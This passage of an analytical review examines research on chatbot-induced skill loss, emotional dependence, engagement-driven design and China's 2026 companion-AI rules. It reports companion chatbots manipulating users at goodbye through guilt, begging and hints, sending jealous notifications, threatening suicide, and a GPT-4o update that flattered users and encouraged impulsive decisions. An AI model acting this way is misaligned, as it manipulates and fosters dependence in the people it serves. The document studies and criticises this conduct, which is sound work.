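Those who think good care builds capacity can say that learners often don't learn when they are given finished answers, and may not notice. This is good evidence for placing a duty on companies that sell study products, and for having a general assistant ask whether a user is trying to learn. It is weaker evidence for protecting skills adults already have, and it gives no reason to offer the shopkeeper hints instead of answers.

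Liberals can point out that the Middlebury students, who could use an ordinary chatbot as they pleased, mostly used it well and learned more. Experience also seems to have made them better at judging its effect. Students who hadn't been allowed AI guessed that it would have raised their scores on the second test by about 25 points, while those who had been allowed it guessed 3, close to the true figure of 4. But the Turkish pupils misjudged its effect even after using it, so liberals should want providers to tell learners about results like theirs.

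These trials do little to weaken the disability activists' argument, because the abilities tested were ones people can develop through practice. If a woman who can't find her words after a stroke did badly on an unaided writing test, the cause would be her stroke rather than a lack of practice.

A more decisive trial would recruit both learners and experienced workers and ask them at the start which skills they wanted to gain or keep. For at least a year, the researchers would randomly give each participant a current assistant that simply answers, an assistant that offers to teach the skills they named, or no AI for tasks that use those skills. They would then test how well participants worked without AI and whether they could find mistakes planted in AI-written work. Anyone who did badly would get a week's practice and a second test, since people who recover that fast were probably just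 out of practice. Few employers would keep staff off AI for a year, so the trial might have to drop the no-AI group. A provider could still use the comparison between the other two groups to decide which assistant to build.

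## Whether chatbots leave their users emotionally dependent

People can keep all their skills and still come to need a chatbot for comfort. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 studies and found that people who use AI compulsively, or depend on it emotionally, also tend to be lonelier. Using a chatbot may have made them lonely by taking up time they would have spent with friends, or they may have turned to it because they were already lonely. Both may also be true, with lonely people turning to a chatbot and then seeing their friends even less. Most of the 37 studies surveyed people only once, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

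Whether chatbots cause dependence affects what providers owe their users. A company whose product makes people dependent may be breaking the duty not to cultivate dependence. If the product instead attracts people who are already lonely and depressed, the company is less to blame. But it would still have many vulnerable customers, and on Goodin's account a protective duty doesn't depend on who caused the vulnerability.

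### Four weeks with ChatGPT

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran one of the first large experiments (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*). The researchers had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the AI, and problematic use.

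None of the assignments made a significant difference to any of these. An earlier version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, reported effects of voice and topic, but the revised version withdraws those findings. With about 330 people in each mode, the trial could have missed small effects.

The researchers did find that people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. But the experiment doesn't show that heavier use caused those outcomes, because participants were randomly assigned a voice or text chatbot and then decided for themselves how long to talk. Long conversations may have made some of them lonelier, or people who felt lonelier that month may have talked for longer. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is better or worse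 than not using one.

MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* describes a companion study in which OpenAI automatically analysed nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and compared users' conversations with how they said they felt about ChatGPT. That study is far larger, but its comparisons have the same weakness as the figures on time spent.

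### Chatbots that try to make friends

A later experiment by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how much a chatbot acted like a friend. The researchers made five versions of the open model Llama-3.1-70B using a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its behaviour in one direction. The coldest version was formal and distant. The warmest joked, talked about feelings and experiences of its own, and showed an interest in its relationship with the user. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of the five versions and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

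People who talked to a warm version of the chatbot felt sadder when the conversations ended than people who talked to a cold one, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. They also felt more understood and were keener to have an AI companion in future. At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye. That was about double the rate in a parallel study in which people talked to the chatbot only once, although participants weren't randomly assigned to the two studies.

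People found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. They also felt less understood as the month went on, and this feeling declined faster with the warm versions. Novelty wears off in a good friendship too, but friends usually come to understand each other better.

Kirk and colleagues looked for people who liked the chatbot less as the month went on but were sadder to leave it, and treated this as a sign that dependence was forming. About 23% fit this pattern. Some would have fit it by chance, because anyone's ratings drift a little over a month. But the warm versions produced about one more such person for every 23 users than the cold versions did. A warm version that discussed personal and emotional matters produced about one more for every 11 users than a cold version that discussed politics.

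This is the best evidence that a chatbot's design can create attachment, because lonely people could not choose the warm version for themselves. A moderately warm chatbot produced the most attachment, while the warmest one put people off. Whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations made little difference, which is surprising because critics often list memory among the risky features. The experiment is weaker evidence about dependence in the sense of serious loss, since someone may feel a bit sad on the last day of a study and forget the chatbot within days.

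### Short relief and longer dependence

In the same experiment, participants felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm version of the chatbot than after talking to a cold one, but this benefit shrank over the month. At four weeks, the warm versions showed no detectable effect on participants' emotional or social health, measures that covered depression, anxiety, loneliness and contact with others. People who had discussed personal and emotional matters had marginally worse emotional health than those who had discussed politics.

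Julian De Freitas and colleagues found more benefit, concluding from their experiments that AI companions reduce loneliness. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) accept that companions can reduce loneliness, but class the experiments among short-term studies that leave the longer-term effects unresolved.

In a third trial, described in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for 21 days. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. Participants who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported that it influenced their dealings with people more. The chatbot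 may therefore have affected some people a good deal, despite having no overall effect. The trial could also have been too small to detect a modest effect on everyone.

A chatbot could relieve loneliness in the short term and still make its user dependent over time, for much the same reason that the frightened child kept going back to her parents' bed. Each conversation gets the lonely man through a bad evening, so he talks to it again the next night. He doesn't find out whether he could have got through the evening alone, or whether his brother would have picked up the phone. If a researcher measured his loneliness before and after each conversation, the chatbot would seem to help every time. But over a year he could still end up lonelier than he would have been without it, because his friendships slowly fade.

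It's also possible that some users get relief while others become dependent. A widow may use a companion chatbot for three hard months and then stop, while another user still can't sleep without it two years later. A trial that reports only averages won't show whether users differ in this way or all go through the same process.

### Taking the assistant away

If chatbot use reduces the time people spend with others, they should socialize more when they stop. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, tested this with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day, and blocked the main services with a browser extension.

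People who stopped using AI for two weeks became less lonely than those who didn't, met more people in person and felt better supported. The effect on loneliness was small, about enough to move someone from the middle of a group of 100 past four of the others. It was still present two weeks after people were free to use AI again. General mood and the time people spent working didn't change.

Most of these people used ChatGPT mainly to get things done. Only about 3% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. During the two weeks, some participants asked relatives for recipes or talked ideas over with colleagues because they couldn't ask an AI. Small requests like these can keep people in touch, and nobody notices when they stop. The old man with the daily carer lost touch with his neighbour in the same way.

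The participants knew what they had given up, and some may have made a point of seeing people. About 26% of the one-day group had dropped out by the end of the experiment, against 14% of the two-week group. The two-week group also earned $80 for complying, while the one-day group earned less than $6. But if the money explained the result, it would probably have improved people's mood as well.

Zhao and colleagues found no sign that the heaviest chatbot users gained most from stopping, although people who had held their accounts for longer did gain more. If time spent with a chatbot made people lonely, the heaviest users should have gained most. The finding therefore makes it somewhat more likely that the heavy users in the MIT trial did badly because of who they were or what was happening in their lives.

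On average, these participants weren't emotionally dependent on ChatGPT, since giving it up for two weeks made them less lonely. But the researchers accepted only people willing to stop using it for $40 a week. Someone as attached to a companion as Mike was to Anne would probably have refused.

### Following users for longer

Experiments on chatbots have lasted weeks, but some effects may take years to appear. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used it intensively at the start tended to use it more for companionship and confide in it more by the second survey. In the second survey, people who were more involved with chatbots spent less time with others in person and had lower wellbeing.

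Zhang and colleagues think the chatbots displaced human company. They may be right, but they measured time with other people only in the second survey, along with the wellbeing it was supposed to explain. A man whose marriage had just ended would have spent fewer evenings in company, felt worse and talked to the chatbot more, and he would look the same in the data as someone whose chatbot use had displaced human company. The associations were also weak. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants were missing from the second survey, and the heaviest users and the people with the highest wellbeing were the least likely to return. The researchers adjusted for this as well as they could.

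The main evidence that distress comes before dependence is *AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 3,843 Chinese schoolchildren, with an average age of 13, in the spring and autumn terms of 2022. Pupils who were more depressed or anxious in the spring scored higher on AI dependence in the autumn, even after the researchers accounted for their earlier dependence, but those who were more dependent in the spring were not noticeably more depressed or anxious by the autumn. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a 2026 review, cites the study but warns that long-term evidence on adolescents is especially limited.

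The pupils' reasons for using AI partly explain the link. Depressed and anxious pupils were more likely to use it to escape from problems or to avoid being alone, and pupils who used it for those reasons were more likely to become dependent. Using AI for fun or to look things up didn't predict dependence.

Huang and colleagues conclude that panic about AI dependence is unnecessary at present. That may have been reasonable for the technology these pupils had, but we can infer little from it about today's AI companions. Their questionnaire counted voice assistants such as Siri as AI. It also named ChatGPT, which is hard to reconcile with the dates of the surveys, since ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022. Very few of the pupils can have spent that year confiding in a chatbot that remembered their earlier conversations.

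*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, another review, reports that Dong and colleagues pooled 21 papers and found that loneliness was associated with more chatbot use, and chatbot use with more loneliness. This would be expected if lonely people seek out chatbots and some of them then become lonelier. Both explanations are probably right, though the evidence for them differs in kind. Kirk's experiment shows that a chatbot's manner can create attachment in people who did not seek it. Huang's study suggests that distress influences who comes to depend on AI. The claim that companions make their regular users lonelier over the years has the weakest support, because nobody has tested it with an experiment.

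### What a dependence score means

Much of this research relies on questionnaires, and a high score for dependence can mean several things. Huang and colleagues used five statements adapted from scales for smartphone addiction, such as having tried and failed to spend less time on AI. Pupils answered from 1, strongly disagree, to 4, strongly agree, and counted as dependent if they averaged above 2. A pupil who chose 2 for four statements and 3 for the fifth would average 2.2 and count as dependent. On this measure, the share of dependent pupils rose from 17% to 24% between the two surveys. The rise may be real, but 24% is a poor estimate of how many pupils had a serious problem.

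Other scales add up things that don't belong together. Dagnino and colleagues describe one that includes finding it hard to stop using ChatGPT, thinking of it as an intimate friend, and always preferring it when looking for information. The first suggests a loss of control and the second attachment, but the third may only mean that ChatGPT is useful. Researchers have also borrowed statements from scales for social media, computers and, in one case, fast food. This assumes that depending on AI is like having an addiction, which is one of the things they should be testing.

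*AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* defines dependence as habitual reliance that leaves students unable to complete academic tasks without AI. The scale in *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* covers insecurity without AI and the need for its reassurance, but also fear of being replaced and pressure to compete. A student could score high because everyone else on her course uses AI. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* combines eight items about trust, compulsive checking and difficulty managing without a chatbot into a single score. Two studies that report "AI dependence" may therefore have measured quite different things.

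*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* measures emotional dependence with only four statements, but they come closer than most measures to what matters for the lonely man. They cover relying on AI to calm down, feeling unsettled when it is unavailable, finding it hard to stop or limit conversations, and struggling to manage one's emotions without it. The researchers separately recorded how often people talked to AI, because a person can talk to it often and enjoy it without losing control.

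The researchers averaged the four answers into one score. One user might agree strongly that the companion calms him and that he would be unsettled without it, but disagree that he finds it hard to stop. Another might give the opposite answers and get the same score, though he would need different help. None of the four statements covers whether the user has lost sleep, money or friends because of the conversations. To distinguish attachment, heavy use and harm, a study would have to measure and report each one separately.

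### How reliance grows

Interviews give a better picture of how people come to depend on a chatbot. For *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), Vecchione, Ye and colleagues interviewed 18 Americans who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, and eight of them also kept diaries for four weeks. Most had started with tasks such as emails or coursework and had drifted into talking about their relationships and worries. One noticed the change only when they wondered, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?"

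Many users had lost other support before turning to a chatbot, or had never had it. Some had given up therapy because of the cost, and others had moved away from their friends and their therapist at the same time. One participant didn't want to wear friends out with complaints, but wouldn't wish on anyone having a bot as the main outlet for such feelings. Several worried about becoming dependent but kept using the chatbot because they had nothing better.

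A shortage of care can lead even someone who isn't especially prone to dependence to rely heavily on a chatbot that nobody designed for the purpose. Taking the chatbot away could then leave that person with no help at all. Zhang and colleagues saw signs of the same drift toward reliance among Character.AI users. Of the 331 people in their second survey who still used chatbots, 173 had originally described the relationship in terms of companionship, and 217 did so a year later.

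Teenagers' accounts are more alarming. Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives*, read 318 posts about Character.AI by users who gave their age as 13 to 17. Many had begun by looking for comfort or playing creatively with characters. They later described lost sleep, worse marks, strained relationships, distress when they couldn't use the app, and returning to it after quitting. Some stopped when they recognised the harm, re-engaged with life offline, or became frustrated with new restrictions on the platform. Having somebody else to talk to may therefore help a teenager more than being told to log off.

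Neither study can show how common such experiences are. Vecchione and colleagues recruited only people who were already turning to chatbots for support. Namvarpour and colleagues found their posts by searching the forum for terms such as "addict", "obsess" and "unhealthy", so most of the posts were bound to describe a problem. A girl who spends an hour on Character.AI at the weekend and then goes out with her friends has no reason to post there. Comparing the 318 posts with the forum's 2.5 million members would understate the problem, since most people who struggle don't post about it.

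Kirk and colleagues' sample gives a better idea of how many people are exposed, because they chose participants to match the British adult population. Before the experiment, 33% of participants said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, including 8% who did so weekly and 4% who did so daily. Nobody has yet measured how many of those daily users would suffer a serious loss if they had to stop.

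## Whether designing for engagement conflicts with the user's independence

Companies may have financial reasons to let more people become dependent on their chatbots. A lonely man who talks to his companion chatbot every night is a good customer, and the company loses his subscription if he makes friends and cancels. A company could make users dependent without anyone intending it, by routinely counting return visits and keeping whatever raises them. The strength of this financial pressure depends a good deal on how the company charges.

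### Selection without intent

Suppose a company tests a version of its companion app that brings up things users told it earlier. It gives 10,000 people the usual version and 10,000 the new one. After a month, 6,000 of the first group and 6,200 of the second are still using the app, so the company adopts the new version. Some of the extra 200 came back because they no longer had to explain who everyone was. Others came back because the companion had asked about their sick dog and it felt rude not to answer. Both count as successes in the test. The company then tests a warmer tone, more follow-up questions and a goodbye that sounds a little disappointed. After twenty such tests, it may have a product that people find hard to leave, although every change looked like an improvement.

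Training can have the same effect. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI (2025) explains that during one stage of training it scores a model's responses, partly on whether users like them, and the model learns to produce more of the kind that score well. Before a release, OpenAI also tries the new model on a small number of users and looks at their ratings and how they use it. People tend to like being agreed with, so a company that trains a model on users' approval can unintentionally teach it to flatter them.

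Choosing features because they increase return visits favours whatever brings people back, harmful or not. A company that kept memory for this reason might do no harm, since memory hardly affected attachment in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues. Warmth is more worrying, because a company that adjusted it until return visits peaked might well settle on the moderate level at which people became most attached.

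### What a subscriber is worth

Some invented numbers show how large the pressure could be. A companion app charges $20 a month, and 5% of its users leave each month, so the average user stays for 20 months (1 divided by 0.05) and pays $400. The company then adds help that builds capacity, such as working out with the man what he might say to his brother. People who need the app less are readier to leave it, so monthly departures rise to 8%. The average stay falls to 12.5 months, and the average user pays $250. To make up the loss, the company would need a better reputation to attract 60% more users, or 75% more if attracting each one costs $50.

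The rise to 8% is a guess, and the argument depends on it. An app that helps people might keep them longer, in which case designing for engagement would not conflict with their independence.

The calculation also leaves out the cost of running the model. Every reply uses computing power, so under a flat fee heavy users cost more than light ones and pay the same. If an hour of conversation costs the company 25 cents, someone who talks for 100 hours a month costs $25 and loses it $5. Now suppose the help also cuts the average user's conversations from 40 hours a month to 10:

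| | Ordinary companion | Companion that builds capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Users leaving each month | 5% | 8% |
| Average stay | 20 months | 12.5 months |
| Revenue per user | $400 | $250 |
| Hours of conversation a month | 40 | 10 |
| Running cost a month | $10 | $2.50 |
| Revenue minus running costs, per user | $200 | $219 |

On these figures the company does slightly better by helping people, even though they leave sooner. If the ordinary user talked for only 20 hours a month, it would do worse, earning $219 instead of $300.

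A company that charges a flat fee therefore wants people to keep subscribing but has no reason to want them to talk for hours. It profits most from customers who pay all year and rarely use the app. However, people who hardly use an app eventually cancel, so the company needs them to use it enough to maintain the habit. It can also limit its most expensive users' messages, which is easier than helping them contact their families. A limit would reduce the time the lonely man spends on the app, but he would still depend on the remaining time just as much.

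### Charging by use and selling advertisements

Charging by use creates a much sharper conflict. Suppose the same user pays 50 cents an hour, and each hour still costs the company 25 cents. If the user spends 40 hours a month on the product for 20 months, the company earns $200 after running costs. If the user spends 10 hours a month for 12.5 months, it earns about $31, and it would need more than six times as many users to earn the same amount.

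According to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, OpenAI earns money from metered access to its models, subscriptions, advertising and e-commerce. A business that pays by usage can watch its bill and change supplier, but someone quarrelling with an AI companion is in a weaker position. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. One 23-year-old woman said that her AI boyfriend blocked her when they argued, and that winning him back used up her free messages so fast that she had to pay for more. Her account shows how the company behind the companion could profit from such quarrels, though not that it planned them.

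With advertising, the incentive to prolong conversations depends on the price. Advertisers can pay per view or per click, according to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* reports an offer in March 2026 of $15 per thousand views, a quarter of the launch price. At $15, one view brings in 1.5 cents, so the imaginary app would have to show about 17 advertisements an hour to cover its running costs, and would have little reason to prolong conversations. At the launch price, showing five an hour would make every extra hour profitable.

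When advertisers pay by the click, a user who asks which tent to buy is worth more to them than one who talks about his late wife for three hours. This gives an AI company more reason to encourage commercial conversations than long ones, though a user who comes back every day is more likely to eventually ask about something to buy.

OpenAI seems to see advertisements partly as a way to pay for messages. It says in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that they help fund the free and cheapest versions, and that users of the free version can turn them off if they accept fewer messages a day. Its advertising principles, which the blogger Manton Reece (2026) quotes, include the promise "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." Reece doubts that a company can resist optimising for advertisements once it earns money from them.

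Anthropic shares the worry about designing for engagement. *Claude is a space to think* argues that advertisements would give the company an incentive to increase how long people use Claude and how often they return, even though the most useful conversation might be short. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic has an interest in criticising a rival's business model, and subscriptions also reward return visits.

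### Goodbyes that keep people talking

Companions can keep people talking without giving them anything they enjoy, and the clearest evidence is how they reply when users say goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had an OpenAI model play the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps, exchanging four messages with a companion and then saying goodbye. Two of the researchers judged whether the companion's reply was manipulative, for example because it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something they would miss, or described the companion grabbing their arm. Replies were manipulative 59% of the time on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI, 13.5% on Chai and 0% on Flourish.

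Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had no premium extras to sell, and its record fits the idea that commercial incentives explain the behaviour. The other results fit less neatly. PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai all carried advertisements, but among the five commercial apps PolyBuzz and Talkie had the highest rates and Chai had the lowest. Users also create characters on Character.AI, and one written as a jealous boyfriend may behave like one whatever the company wants.

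De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies keep people talking. They had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes to a companion called Jessie and then choose a farewell message. Jessie answered with one of six replies. After a neutral goodbye, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 more messages. If Jessie said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6. If it said it existed only for them and begged them not to leave, they stayed for 42 seconds and sent 0.9.

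Curiosity explained much of people's response when Jessie hinted that it had something to tell them, and anger helped explain why they wrote more after each of the manipulative replies. Enjoyment didn't explain the extra time or messages. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. People repeated that they were leaving in about three-quarters of them and replied politely in over 40%. One participant reassured Jessie and told it to take care of itself.

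A company would be badly mistaken to count these messages as a sign of satisfaction. But even the most effective reply kept people less than 90 seconds longer, and they were paid participants who had just met Jessie. The experiment doesn't show that anyone would have come back the next day, let alone become dependent.

Manipulation can also drive customers away. In another experiment, 1,137 people each read one farewell and rated, out of 100, how inclined they would be to stop using the app. The average was 46 after a neutral reply, 70 after the begging one and 74 after one in which the companion grabbed the user's arm. It was 43 after the hint about one more thing, and the difference from the neutral reply could be due to chance. The risk of losing customers may therefore lead companies to drop the clumsy tactics but keep the hint, which works best. However, the participants only imagined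 the situation, and someone already attached to a companion might be much more forgiving.

### Companions that seem to need their users

De Freitas has since suggested another reason people might find it hard to leave. People are motivated to seek comfort and, separately, to give it. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, a companion that acts distressed appeals to both motives. A user who leaves gives up a source of comfort and also seems to abandon someone who needs them. De Freitas calls this caregiving-system capture. C. S. Lewis warned against helpers who need to be needed, and a companion of this kind puts its user in that role.

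Some of the young adults in Chen and Hiniker's study described companion chatbots that expressed insecurity about the relationship. One woman's companion kept asking whether she really loved him, and didn't believe her no matter how often she swore she did. A man who used ChatGPT as his companion told it he was tired of studying, and it wondered in reply whether he would stop talking to it when his life got better. He asked what was worrying it, and the conversation turned from his tiredness to the chatbot's feelings.

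Guilt explained none of the extra engagement in the farewell experiment, which is a difficulty for the theory. Perhaps people don't feel responsible for a companion after 15 minutes but might after a year. De Freitas predicts that appeals for care work better on people who are more attached, and that feeling responsible for the AI partly explains why some users see less of other people. Neither prediction has been tested, and 16 interviews can't settle the matter, particularly since some participants had already posted publicly about their relationships.

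It is also hard to tell from a conversation what the company intended. In the study's most alarming story, a woman said her Character.AI companion threatened suicide when she tried to end the relationship. A user had based the companion on a book character with a mental illness, so the threat may have come more from the book than from any attempt to increase engagement. The company was still responsible for how its product treated her, but the threat isn't good evidence that the company meant to stop her from leaving.

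Notifications reveal more about a company's choices. Another woman said that when she visited her boyfriend's city, her AI companion sent messages to her phone asking why she was with somebody else. The jealousy may have come from the character, but it could send those messages only because the company let it send notifications.

General-purpose chatbots can also be hard to leave, sometimes for more mundane reasons. A user interviewed by Vecchione and colleagues told a chatbot to stop asking questions, and it answered, "Okay, I won't bother you." This annoyed the user because the chatbot still had the last word. Vecchione and colleagues regard such weak endings as a way of retaining users. A simpler explanation is that software built to answer every message will always have the last word. Ending every answer with a new question is different, because the company could train the model to stop.

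### Training on approval

The effects of training on approval can be much harder to see than farewell messages. In *Who's in Charge?*, the largest study of the problem, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that might give users false beliefs, lead them to hand over their moral judgements, or make important personal decisions for them. About one conversation in 1,300 carried a severe risk of false beliefs. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with fewer than 1% of those about software.

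The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Risky conversations received higher approval, but when actual harm seemed to have occurred, ratings depended on the kind of harm. They were above average when people seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below average when people had acted against their own values, often with signs of regret. Approval therefore seems a fair guide to harm only when users notice it.

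This doesn't prove that training on approval makes a model more harmful, so the researchers tested one step of that training. Developers often train a separate preference model to predict which answers people would prefer, and use it to score the assistant's. The researchers invented 360 conversations likely to draw a disempowering answer from Claude, such as telling a user what to do about a decision that should reflect their own values. They generated 32 answers to each and used a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to choose among them. If the preference model had favoured disempowering answers, giving it more answers to choose from would have raised the share of disempowering ones it selected.

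The share barely changed. This preference model didn't push Claude towards such answers as strongly as users' ratings might have, but it didn't push Claude away from them either. The conversations were artificial and the AI judge was sometimes inconsistent, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

Giving users' ratings more weight in training can make a model flatter them. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and started withdrawing it within days. The update flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. A few days later it added that the update had used users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training signal. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal,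 which had been keeping flattery in check.

OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't stop the update. Results on its standard tests looked good, and users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and sided with the users. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call". It also hadn't yet included its research on emotional reliance in its pre-release checks.

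This episode is the best evidence that selection can go wrong without anyone intending it. OpenAI gives no sign that it wanted the model to flatter users, and it says its rules discouraged flattery. The episode also shows that a company will sometimes act despite favourable figures. OpenAI promised afterwards to give long-term satisfaction more weight, and to block releases over bad behaviour even when trials with users went well. But this flattery was crude enough to notice quickly, and a model that agreed with people only slightly too often might have stayed in use for years.

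Flattery can lead to dependence. One of the women in Chen and Hiniker's study said she turned to her companion more often because he reliably took her side against her boyfriend. A friend who sometimes sided with the boyfriend would have been less pleasant to talk to but perhaps more useful.

### When coming back is a good sign

Return visits can be a sign that a service is good, as they are for dentists and libraries. An accountant who uses an AI service every day to arrange her assistants' shifts would stop if it kept making mistakes, so her continued use is some evidence that it works. A company that ignored return visits might keep a bad product going for longer.

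In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people did what they came to do. It adds that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked, and it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. But it tracks whether people return each day, week or month, because it thinks this shows ChatGPT is useful. OpenAI says its interests match its users', since people who get real help will keep subscribing.

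The argument that people come back to a chatbot because it serves them well is fairly convincing for tasks whose results they can check. If ChatGPT writes code that doesn't run, the programmer finds out and may go elsewhere. The argument is less convincing for comfort, because someone who feels better and someone who can no longer sleep without the chatbot may both come back the next day. Zhao and colleagues had daily ChatGPT users give up AI, and those who became less lonely had been coming back to something that wasn't serving them well in that respect, however useful it was otherwise.

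OpenAI's disclaimer about time spent also reveals little about dependence. A company that relies on flat monthly fees has reason to want people to return but little reason to care how long they stay, which is close to what OpenAI says it measures. OpenAI may be sincere, but a ten-minute conversation that someone needs to get through the evening may be worth as much to the company as an hour-long one they could easily do without.

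Reducing engagement would have drawbacks for users too. The people Vecchione and colleagues interviewed valued having something cheap and immediately available that didn't judge them and helped them put their feelings into words. If a company made its chatbot cold so that nobody became attached to it, these people would lose help that some of them couldn't get elsewhere. They would lose much less if the company removed only the tricks used when they try to leave, since a warm conversation can end with a plain goodbye.

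Designing for engagement doesn't always conflict with the user's independence. A conflict is most likely when users can't easily judge whether the help is doing them good, and when the company earns more if they spend extra hours on the product or put off leaving it. The lonely man's companion meets both conditions, but a tool for checking invoices may not meet either.

### What a company's own data could show

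Outsiders can see what a chatbot writes, but not why the company kept the features that produce it. The most useful record would list every feature the company tested, its effect on return visits, what users thought of it months later, and whether the company adopted it. If managers regularly rejected features that increased return visits but that users later regretted, the incentive would matter much less than it appears to from the invented figures.

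A company could also run a direct, six-month test in which a random group of users gets a companion that says a plain goodbye, asks fewer follow-up questions and never sends a notification that sounds hurt. The company would then ask these users and a comparison group whether they were glad of the time they had spent with the companion, how often they had seen other people, and how they would manage if the service closed. If the first group came back less often but was just as satisfied and saw more of their friends, the extra visits under the usual design were worth little. If the first group missed the notifications and felt lonelier without them, the company would have a good reason to offer them.

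The company could test whether approval is safe to train on by showing people advice they rated highly six months earlier and asking them to rate it again. It would also have to disclose how much weight it gives such ratings and return visits in training. If departures rise, as they did from 5% to 8% in the invented example, the company can ask people why they cancelled and find out whether the extra departures come from people who have made friends or from people who found the new advice irritating.

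The most revealing figure might be the share of a company's revenue that comes from people who have tried to cut down and failed. The company could count users who set a time limit and kept overriding it, or who cancelled and came back within a week. Some of them will have changed their minds, so it would need to ask whether they still wanted to cut down. A company that earned 2% of its revenue from people who wished they could stop could easily afford to help them, but one that earned 40% that way would find it very hard, and its users would have good reason to want to know the figure.

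## Laws against emotional dependence and the withdrawal of AI companions

Some governments now regulate how far companies' chatbots may encourage dependence. In July 2026 China banned AI services from inducing emotional dependence in adults as well as children. Several large companies responded by removing companions that people had confided in for years, and some of those people were heartbroken. The ban might have kept them from becoming dependent if it had existed when they first downloaded the apps, but by the time it came, it helped take away something they already depended on. When help backfires like this, the vulnerability it creates is called pathogenic, whether the help comes from a company or a government.

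### What China's rules require

On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services, which took effect on 15 July. The Measures cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of talking to provide continuing emotional interaction, as Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains. They exclude customer service bots, work assistants and teaching tools that don't provide such interaction.

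Translators differ over the central ban, in Article 8. In City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's translation of the full text, a provider may not pander to users so much that it induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages their real relationships. An English summary from a Chinese newspaper, Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), puts "or" between the parts, which would make them separate bans. Under the Japanese version, the lonely man's provider would break the rule only if his dependence also damaged a real relationship, such as the one with his brother. Under the English version, inducing the dependence would be enough.

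Article 10 prohibits providers from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users psychologically or lead them into dependence. This would cover a company that set out to be its users' only friend. It could easily miss a company that made people dependent without aiming to, just by keeping whatever features raised return visits. Article 8 covers such a company better because it doesn't mention goals.

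Providers also have more concrete duties. They must make clear to users that they are talking to an AI, and repeat this prominently, for example in a pop-up, when someone shows signs of excessive dependence. After every two hours of continuous use, they must remind users to watch the time. Latham & Watkins list this reminder among the measures for users who show signs of dependence, but in City-Yuwa's full text it applies to everyone. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not obstruct them by continuing the conversation. That would rule out the most effective farewell in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, a hint from the companion that it had one more thing to say.

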